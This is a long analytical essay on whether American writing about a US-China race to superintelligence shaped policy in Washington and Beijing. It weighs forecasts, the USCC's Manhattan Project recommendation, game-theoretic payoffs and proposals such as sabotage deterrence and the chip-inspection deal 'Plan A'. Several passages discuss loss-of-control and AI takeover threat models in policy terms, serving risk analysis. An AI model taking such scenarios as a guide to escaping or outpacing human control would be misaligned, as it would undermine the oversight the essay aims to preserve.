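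ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked in 2025 that nobody in the leadership's compound was "feeling the AGI", a claim the Qiushi article makes harder to defend. The Believer noted that worrying about such a catastrophe implies taking very powerful AI seriously. But if a government believes in superintelligence and fears it, it has a reason to hold back as well as a reason to race. The Qiushi article didn't call for a slowdown, and although Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, he wants China to catch up. Beijing seems to take the danger seriously but, for now, doesn't seem to consider it a reason to wait.

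### Wanting to race and being unable to

The Chinese government may want to race for superintelligence but be unable to, or it may be racing in secret. Both possibilities limit how much anyone can conclude from the public record, though they weaken some kinds of evidence more than others.

Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent estimate that Beijing has decided to race. A racing government would quite likely publish cautious plans anyway, so suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it would, against 95 per cent for a government that wasn't racing. Reading cautious plans should then lower the estimate only to about 27 per cent. Now suppose there is only a 20 per cent chance that a racing government would leave its chips scattered, against 90 per cent for one that wasn't racing. Finding them scattered would, on its own, lower the original estimate to about 9 per cent. The figures are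 invented, but anyone who thinks documents are easier to fake than data centres will also find scattered chips stronger evidence than cautious plans.

A chip shortage weakens the second inference but does not invalidate it. Chips of different makes and quality are hard to combine into one cluster, and their owners may include rival companies and local governments that don't want to give them up. If these obstacles had a 50 per cent chance of stopping a racing government from gathering its chips, the estimate would fall only to about 19 per cent. The executives at the Beijing summit said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and that the shortage forced them to concentrate on current projects. China may therefore be focusing on applications partly because it lacks the chips to do otherwise.

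The critics sometimes write as if a lack of capacity were the same as a lack of desire. The difference matters because an American essay might help persuade a government that doesn't yet want superintelligence, but a government that lacks only the chips will start when it has them, regardless of what Americans write. The public evidence shows more clearly that no large state race was visible than whether China lacked the desire or only the chips.

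### How the forecasts about China have fared

"AI 2027" made the more precise forecast. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese leadership merges the best laboratories into a collective under DeepCent, which gets nearly half of the country's AI computing power, and creates a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Aschenbrenner gave no date for China's awakening but was more specific about how it could catch up.

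| Forecast | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Party commits to an all-out AI push in mid-2026 ("AI 2027") | No public decision to pursue AGI or superintelligence; officials treat AI as a central field of rivalry |
| The leading laboratories merge under state control ("AI 2027") | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu remain separate |
| One project gets nearly half of China's AI computing power ("AI 2027") | No public sign of it; Alibaba is expanding its own data centres |
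| The best Chinese company is about six months behind ("AI 2027") | Chinese researchers say "months or more" |
| China can build the chips it needs, at a higher cost (Aschenbrenner) | New chips from Alibaba and Huawei, but the largest training runs often still use Nvidia's |
| Electricity constrains the largest clusters more than chips do (Aschenbrenner) | Chinese executives name computing capacity and export controls as the main obstacles |

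The AI 2027 team was roughly right about the size of the lag and, so far, wrong about the state's response to it. If the executives' estimate is right, the scenario also overestimated China's share of computing power. An American advantage of at least ten to one would leave China with at most about 9 per cent of the two countries' combined computing power, while the scenario gave it 12 per cent of the whole world's. China could still have a small secret programme, but the project in "AI 2027" is far too big to have stayed secret, because it would have taken chips and researchers away from companies whose customers and shareholders would have noticed.

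Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, quotes a later passage in which Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI mean "critical gaps in military capability tomorrow". In the real November of 2026, the vocabulary had arrived roughly as *AI 2027* had predicted, but Qiushi used the phrase "intelligence explosion" to warn of a threat to human survival.

AI 2027 dated China's awakening to mid-2026, which had passed only a few months earlier. AI 2027's own assessment put progress in 2025 at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and at that rate the events of mid-2026 would fall in early 2027. It would be fair to allow the forecast more time, at least if China's awakening depends on the progress of the models. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would change its mind if the government or major investors began centralising resources radically while changing their public tone. The tone has changed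 somewhat since then, but no comparable centralisation is visible.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are harder to judge, because he described much of what China could do as a possibility to plan for. He was right that Chinese companies could come close to the American frontier despite the export controls, but he expected them to need stolen algorithms and paid less attention to what they might invent. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes their resilience to better software, chips that comply with the controls, and models that need less computing power. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. That is a kind of copying, but it is far less than stealing a finished model, which is what Aschenbrenner feared. A theft like that might never become public.

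## What the texts changed in Washington and Beijing

Vice President JD Vance read "AI 2027", but he may not have agreed with it, and even if he did, it may not have changed anything he did in office. People who make claims about the influence of these essays and scenarios often conflate reading, agreement and causation. Separating them shows that the evidence for the four steps of the loop is very uneven.

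| Step in the loop | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A text persuades American officials that China is racing towards AGI | Plausible | A commission urged Congress to race to AGI five months after "Situational Awareness" came out |
| The officials speed up American development as a result | Missing | Washington did speed up, but officials gave other reasons |
| Chinese officials notice and speed up their own | Documented for chip controls, missing for the texts | China's spending on its own chip industry |
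| Americans take this as proof that the text was right | Documented only for a Chinese advance with no known link to the texts | The White House's reaction to DeepSeek |

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, made 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first of the ten urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the report, all 12 commissioners voted to approve it, but they voted on the whole document, so they may not all have strongly supported this recommendation.

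In particular, the commissioners wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The recommendation appears without a citation in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report chapter whose main text on AI names neither Aschenbrenner nor his essay. That text does use the phrase "situational awareness", but in its ordinary military sense, in a passage on how AI might help Chinese commanders. "AI 2027" came out the following April, so it can't have influenced the recommendation.

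Aschenbrenner's essay could have influenced the Commission's report, but the dates don't prove that it did. The Commission held the hearing behind the chapter on 1 February 2024, four months before he published the essay (USCC hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024). It stopped updating the report on 11 October, four months after he published.

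The Commission's wording doesn't look borrowed from "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner cared a lot about protecting laboratories from spies, but neither of the Commission's two measures does that. He also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, whereas the commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The chapter refers to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model. Anyone working from the essay would have made fewer mistakes like these. The commissioners could still have picked up the general idea from him, or from people who had read him.

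They could also have found the idea elsewhere. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

The chapter's evidence doesn't support the recommendation very well. The commissioners described Chinese efforts to use AI for economic growth and military power, and reported "mixed success". They judged the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models, and cited Alibaba's chairman, who thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind. They presented no evidence of a Chinese programme to build AGI. Yet one of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

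The gap in the evidence shows only that the commissioners got the premise from somewhere else, though a critic could fairly say that a narrative works by supplying premises the evidence doesn't. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter akash thought it likely that Aschenbrenner's essay had been influential. Another commenter, Habryka, doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written it without the ideas and mentors of the effective altruism and AI safety communities. These are opinions from people who know those communities, and nobody on the Commission has confirmed them.

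USCC's staff working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the Commission's 2024 definition of AGI but warned mainly about open models and the data that China collects as its factories adopt AI. It argued that China could build these advantages even if the United States successfully restricted China's access to computing power for training. This concern about diffusion fits poorly with a Manhattan Project for AGI.

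### Readers close to power

The evidence that Vance read "AI 2027" is his own remark to Ross Douthat in May 2025. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also count Vance among its readers in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, but add no evidence.

Vance already favored moving fast before he read AI 2027. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When he later told Douthat that he didn't know whether the government could pause, because China might carry on, he may have been repeating his old view, or he may have become slightly more open to a pause. Neither reading supports the claim that the scenario persuaded him to race China.

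Ivanka Trump, who held no office then or later, recommended "Situational Awareness" on X in September 2024. A commenter in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* suggested that her post might have mattered more than the Commission's report, given how much her father values personal loyalty. *America's Superintelligence Project* links to the report, her post and the essay in its notes, which shows that people who followed the subject saw them as connected but is not evidence of what Donald Trump thought.

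Dean Ball, a reader with more direct influence, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser in 2025. In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he discusses Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will need enormous infrastructure, but leans "instinctively against" using nuclear weapons or the Manhattan Project as a guide to AGI.

The officials most likely to agree with Aschenbrenner had mostly formed their views before he published his essay. According to Transformer, short timelines and decisive strategic advantage became popular ideas in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Biden's officials built their China policy around them. Transformer also cites a WIRED report that traces the 2022 chip controls to a few people, among them Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. If that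 history is right, people who held these ideas brought them into government when they took jobs there, and the essay was hardly necessary. Aschenbrenner may have encouraged officials who already agreed with him, but they left office seven months after he published it.

Scholars are appropriately cautious about Aschenbrenner's influence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest and quote him as the clearest example of the view they oppose, but they say only that his essay has "reportedly" been influential in American policy circles.

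### Racing for market share

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. The plan opens by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Its next sentence says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a different prize from the one in Aschenbrenner's argument, although the opening line sounds similar.

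David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory the same way. Transformer quotes him as saying that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI would arrive soon a harmful distraction and said that events had all but disproved it. These officials wanted to export as much American hardware and software as possible, a goal that did not require believing in superintelligence.

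Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a contest is a race only if it has a clearly defined goal, and that this is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal, since the winner could stop everyone else from competing. A contest for market share has no such goal, so a country can tolerate coming second for a while.

The plan did aim to speed up American AI through fewer regulations, quicker approval of infrastructure, less state legislation and more government purchasing, especially by the Pentagon. So Washington was doing what the loop predicts, but mostly for reasons that Krishnan and Sacks could have given even if neither disputed text had existed.

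The loosening of chip controls fits badly with Aschenbrenner's argument but follows naturally from theirs. Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. That makes sense in a contest over technology standards, although chip companies were also lobbying for looser controls.

Krishnan and Sacks didn't speak for everyone in the administration, whose officials Transformer describes as divided over whether AGI is imminent. The two men may also have changed their minds since their 2025 statements. And Chinese officials may take "dominance" to mean something worse than American officials intend, so the US government could help start a race even if it doesn't believe in one.

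The last step of the loop, in which Americans treat Chinese progress as proof, happened in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Within days, Sacks used R1 to argue for American acceleration. He said it "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that held American companies back. But there is no sign that DeepSeek built R1 because anyone in China had read an American essay, so this step happened without the earlier ones.

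### Testing race messages on the public

Unlike the history of a few officials, an experiment can separate the effect of a message from the opinions people already held. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one on 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short articles: a call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, a warning that the race could lead to catastrophic war, or a similar warning that appealed to humanity's common good. Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should cooperate with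 China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

Only one of the three articles, the plain warning about catastrophic war, noticeably changed people's answers, reducing support for military investment. The call to stay ahead of China, which was the closest to Aschenbrenner's message, had little effect.

This result gives some support to Kokotajlo's hope that describing the danger will make people want to avoid it. It is weaker evidence against the critics than it looks, because even the control group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that announcement, which worries the critics most. It also tested members of the public with a few sentences about weapons and surveillance, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. A closer test would give officials or their staff a forecast of AGI, vary whether it mentions China, and ask what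 they would fund.

### What Chinese readers saw of "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" could alarm Beijing directly only if people there read the part about the race, and a small qualitative study of Chinese-language coverage suggests that many readers never saw that part. The researchers searched news sites, forums, video platforms, microblogs and personal blogs, both directly and with an AI research tool. They focused on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after the scenario came out, and analysed nine items: an article that ran on two mainstream sites, a forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

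The article that ran in the most prominent outlets, Sina Finance and The Paper, came out within a day of the scenario's release. It included a timeline that omitted every reference to China, including the stolen model, the nationalised research and the Chinese company DeepCent. The timeline described AI that learns to improve itself and overtakes its human researchers, but readers could not have learned from it that the United States and China were supposed to be racing.

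Several others made similar cuts. One video, a 46-minute excerpt from Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, stopped before they discussed the race with China. A blogger on Tencent News left out DeepCent and the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that it had woken ahead of schedule. The most faithful retelling appeared on a site called Juejin, where its author presented it as science fiction. The post had 24 views two weeks later.

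The forum thread, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, was much more popular, with about 155,000 views and at least 36 answers. Some contributors dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many resented how it portrayed China. A few said the Chinese government should be more hawkish towards the United States or should "reunite with Taiwan". Critics fear this reaction, but it came from anonymous forum users, who may have already held these views.

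Fewer Chinese-language sources mention "Situational Awareness." Contributors to the Zhihu thread referred to Aschenbrenner's work, and one of them, Hu Yiming, described "AI 2027" as part of an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" that he associated with people around OpenAI. So some Chinese readers knew the American argument well enough to name it and disagree with it.

The study also tried to infer what the Chinese government thought from what it censored. People in China could open the "AI 2027" website without special software, even though the scenario imagines a coup against the Party. The study suggested that Beijing might not yet have regarded competition over AGI as a national security priority. It also suggested that censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone was reading this. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because it fits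 how Chinese censorship works in general. The cuts in the published versions were probably mostly self-censorship.

None of the nine items came from an official, so the study can't show what people in government read or thought. Ministries can commission their own translations, and some officials read English. The study does cast doubt on the idea that "AI 2027" set off a public clamour in China for a race.

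The Action Plan seems to have had a clearer effect on at least one person. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails. Sacks told this to Transformer, which doesn't name the participant.

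The complaint is believable, since recommending caution is harder when the rival government has just announced that it intends to win. But it is one person's account, reported secondhand, and it concerns a government document rather than an essay. It also doesn't show that anyone senior in Beijing changed course. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

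### Beijing's response to the chip controls

Chinese officials have responded far more visibly to American actions than to American essays. In March 2023, five months after the first big chip controls, the State Council said that global competition and foreign "containment" made it necessary to speed up technological self-reliance. USCC gives figures for what followed:

- In 2023, China imported $42.5 billion of chip-making equipment, almost $15 billion more than Taiwan, the next-largest importer.
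- In April 2024, Beijing's city government offered to refund part of what companies spent on Chinese AI processors, and aimed to make the city's AI computing self-reliant by 2027.
- In May 2024, the third round of the national semiconductor fund raised almost a third as much as the $150 billion or more that the Economist Intelligence Unit estimated the Chinese state had put into chips over the previous ten years.

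All of this happened before Aschenbrenner published. The Commission, which favours tight controls, accepts that these controls helped spur China's chip industry to develop faster. They didn't start the effort, since China had set targets for domestic chips as early as 2015. Even so, this is a documented case in which Washington acted, Beijing cited American pressure as a reason to do more, and Americans then cited China's progress as a reason for further action.

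The critics' strongest argument concerns these export controls. Transformer argues that fear of China reaching AGI first partly motivated Biden's chip policy. If so, beliefs about AGI helped produce the controls, which in turn contributed to China's drive to make its own chips. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Karthik Tadepalli asked whether calling for export controls was really so different from calling for an arms race, which is a good question for safety researchers who supported the controls and now regret the race.

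But the ideas that started this chain of events were already circulating in 2022, so "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" came too late to cause them. The chain also ends with China making more chips, which it would want for phones, cars and missiles even if nobody in the Party knew about superintelligence.

China has also reacted to new technology without a threat to prompt it. When Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player in May 2017, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council published its national AI plan two months later. A plan of that size must have been in preparation before the match, but the defeat helped draw money and attention to it. ChatGPT shocked China's AI industry again in 2022. Because the government reacts this way to working systems, it has less need of essays predicting what they might become.

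### What would show that the loop had closed

A Chinese acceleration that follows an American one wouldn't be enough to show that Beijing had been frightened into a race. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, Chinese companies will speed up whenever American ones do, because they have more to copy, whether or not Beijing is frightened.

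Better evidence would show the reasons behind a decision. In Washington, this might be a briefing paper or sworn testimony in which an official says that one of these texts changed their estimate of China's intentions, followed by the official's support for a programme they had previously opposed. In Beijing, it might be a planning document or leadership speech that cites American pursuit of superintelligence as the reason for pooling the country's scattered chips under state control. A document that cited only the American chip controls would not implicate the essays.

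The critique would be weaker if Chinese plans predated the essays, or if China's build-up continued at the same pace after Washington dropped the language of dominance and offered a deal.

Such evidence from Beijing may stay secret for decades. The Commission's case should be much easier to settle, because its members and staff know who first proposed the Manhattan Project recommendation and what that person had been reading.

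## Whether the race narrative pushed cooperation aside

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want an agreement with China eventually, but only once the United States is ahead and can set the terms. Their critics object mainly to this order, arguing that a government that tries to win first may never negotiate, and that the attempt to win could end in disaster before any talks begin.

### Getting ahead first

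Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for safety. In Situational Awareness, he expects that developers may have to slow down in the middle of the intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, or move much of their computing power from building stronger models to making sure they can control the ones they have. He would "cash in" part of the lead to do this. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

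He also wants the United States to use its lead to bargain. Once it was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who could build it. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb, and ultimately backed the deal with its own military power. He thinks adversaries who knew they had lost would accept the offer, and that making it would reduce the risk of a last-ditch attack on Western projects.

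Aschenbrenner would not make the offer sooner because he thinks a few months of secret work on superintelligence could put a country that cheated on a treaty permanently ahead. He compares such a treaty to total nuclear disarmament, under which either the United States or the Soviet Union could have secretly built a few bombs and dictated to the other. The two countries could cut their arsenals safely in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little.

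His plan works only if superintelligence is decisive, the United States can get about two years ahead, its leaders would spend that lead on safety, and China would let this happen. A two-year lead already looks doubtful, because Chinese companies have come close to the American frontier largely through their own engineering, which better security at American laboratories would not have stopped.

Amodei's entente strategy would share AI's benefits earlier and with more countries. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits to a growing group of supporting countries, much as Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in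 the 1950s. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

This plan works only if chip limits hold long enough to matter, the coalition scales up quickly without losing control of what it builds, and the excluded governments prefer a share of the benefits to a fight. The last condition is harder to meet in Amodei's version than in Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would promise China's rulers that nobody would interfere with them, whereas Amodei wants countries to support a strategy to promote democracy in return for AI's benefits. The Chinese Communist Party could reasonably see that as a request to give up power gradually.

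### What the winner would do next

Max Tegmark attacked the entente soon after Amodei proposed it, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He reports that the RAND Corporation uses the same name for the strategy, while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AGI. He argues that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, both will cut corners, and the first to finish will have built something it can't control. Tegmark thinks both sides would lose this race, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

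He would rather have each government, out of self-interest, set binding safety standards for its own AI companies and let those companies build any tools that meet them. Even if Washington doesn't trust Beijing, it can still want American companies to keep control of their products. Once both countries had such rules, they could press other countries to adopt them.

Tegmark's argument depends heavily on how likely the winner is to lose control. If the chance is high, he is right that there is no benefit in finishing first, but if it is one in a thousand, the winner gains a great deal and there is again a reason to race. Amodei has put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, so he can't dismiss the argument, but he could reply that a careful coalition would face a lower risk than a careless rival.

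In *winning arms races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner does after winning. He recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union could build its own nuclear arsenal. That would at least have been a plan for keeping America's nuclear supremacy, but it was never going to happen. Gwern thinks people who want to win the AI race face the same problem, because a lead is temporary unless its holder is willing to use force to preserve it. He doesn't consider asking the AGI for a better idea to be a plan.

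The nuclear record is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of negotiating from clear superiority. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. The agreement that lasted was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, much of which the two rivals drafted together, when each had thousands of warheads, to stop other countries from getting any. Aschenbrenner could answer that the few bombs America had in 1946 gave it far less dominance than he expects from superintelligence. That is true, but it means his strategy depends on the size of the advantage and has little support from history.

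### A race that defeats its own purpose

In "The Manhattan Trap", written in late 2024, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race also show why racing is a mistake. Their imagined opponent believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. The argument then has three parts:

- **War.** If China understands that it is about to become permanently defenceless, it has every reason to attack the American project before it succeeds.
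- **Loss of control.** If both governments understand what is at stake, both will hurry, and neither will have time to make its systems safe.
- **Power at home.** If superintelligence can overpower a foreign army, the few people who control it can also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, and that cooperation is better and achievable. Someone who rejects the argument's assumptions need not accept this conclusion, but those assumptions are also the main reason to race.

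Aschenbrenner accepts more of this than his critics usually mention. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and in a footnote he foresees attempts to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before their owners gain a permanent lead. His solution is a lead large enough to deter such attacks. But a rival that expects a two-year lead to develop would have its best chance to attack while the lead was still small.

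Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. They expect officials to dismiss superintelligence for now, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power fighting another over research that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, citing the precedent of the United States risking nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from there. Their doubts weaken the first part of "The Manhattan Trap", but officials who don't believe in superintelligence also have little reason to race for it.

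An October 2026 paper takes its title from three risks: war, losing the race, and loss of control. At most one country can win, and it may not be America. The paper describes loss of control as the worst risk because it could endanger everyone's survival.

They also ask how Aschenbrenner's plan would work in practice. The US government would have to build superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its safety rules or overthrow it without unbearable losses. It would also have to want safety rules once it had won. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control. This objection reinforces Futerman's doubt that a government mobilised for a race would slow down once it was ahead.

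### Whether restraint pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a completely selfish country. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and then change two of them.

| Payoff to a country | Supporters of racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

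The first set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of mutual racing because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that racing is no longer better in every case. With the new payoffs, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races. A country that sees any chance of its rival racing should therefore race. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the same conclusion follows from the ranking of the payoffs alone.

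Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case rests on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's. If racing makes the rival 90 per cent likely to race as well, racing is worth 1.2 on average. Restraint is worth more than that only if it brings the chance of the rival racing below 60 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much Beijing would respond to American restraint. If China has not committed itself to a race, as most of the public evidence suggests, the United States could gain by not provoking one. If China is already determined to race, these payoffs favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, although they note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

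The critics' argument about safety research is more persuasive. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of racing, that slowing down would gain little because researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, which is useful only if somebody can stop development when the results are bad. A company or country in a race has given up much of its ability to do that.

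Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance. A country may need AI many generations ahead of its rival's before it can overpower that rival. Such a gap is hard to open if the rival can steal the leading model, copy it by training on its output, or sabotage the data centre where it runs. They say people generally place AI companies at the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth can withstand the most capable states. Aschenbrenner uses this weakness to argue for locking down the laboratories and racing, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it as a reason to think that nobody can gain a large enough lead. If they are right, coming second is also less frightening than the race narrative implies.

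### Leverage and cheating

Supporters of an American lead can fairly reply that China needs a reason to agree to a deal. But in an online discussion under *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of his later plan, Kokotajlo wrote that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead. An American lead should therefore make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but it also makes Washington less willing, as in the failed diplomacy of "AI 2027". Leverage alone may not produce an agreement, because the country that has it may prefer to keep it.

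Cheating is the other serious worry, even in an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want any agreement to include verification, which tells each side whether the other is complying, and enforcement, which penalizes cheating. They admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Economic sanctions are the usual method, but a government that expected superintelligence within months might accept almost any sanctions to get it.

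"Superintelligence Strategy", published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers a position between racing and trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the national commission that warned of China's rise in AI, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to building superintelligence. A government could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

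Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn against a race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. They share Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be decisive, and infer from it that rivals would never let America finish building it.

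Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study but see several ways it could fail. Unless both governments already believe in it, one of them will recklessly press ahead. If AI companies learn to defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only remaining threat, and a government might fire them at a data centre after guessing wrongly what was inside. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres, so there may be no obvious target. Deterrence could provide a few years' delay, but someone would still have to decide how to use that time.

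### From the slowdown ending to "Plan A"

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes a deal, but only after the United States has built its own superintelligence. The United States then offers resources in deep space to China's weaker superintelligence in return for its cooperation. This resembles Aschenbrenner's sequence of getting ahead, using part of the lead for safety and negotiating from strength.

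In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the deal comes first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen among the plan's six authors and quotes their call for a "verified slowdown".

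Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox. The first is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions while letting AI research continue at a more normal pace. The second is research transparency, which would require companies to publish how they train their models while keeping customers' conversations private. The third is to spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up. The fourth is to keep the arrangement reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the world is roughly where it was before.

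Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, describes the inspection system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.
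2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent.
3. They put all of these chips in licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other side can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.

The remaining 1.5 per cent could run a secret project, but the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The hardware doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of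 2028, so work on the hardware would need to start almost at once.

The plan is a slowdown only by its authors' standards. The two countries would jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones. By then the economy would be growing so fast that governments would have to cap growth at one doubling a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs.

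| Strategy | When the bargain comes | Why China would go along | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's lead | After America has clearly won | It has no better option | Needs a lead of years, and a rival that waits |
| Amodei's entente | Gradually, as the coalition grows | To share the benefits and avoid isolation | Asks autocracies to support the promotion of democracy |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Threats take its place | It fears attack | May leave missiles as the only credible threat |
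| Plan A | Before superintelligence | It is behind, and inspectors watch both sides | America gives up much of its lead |

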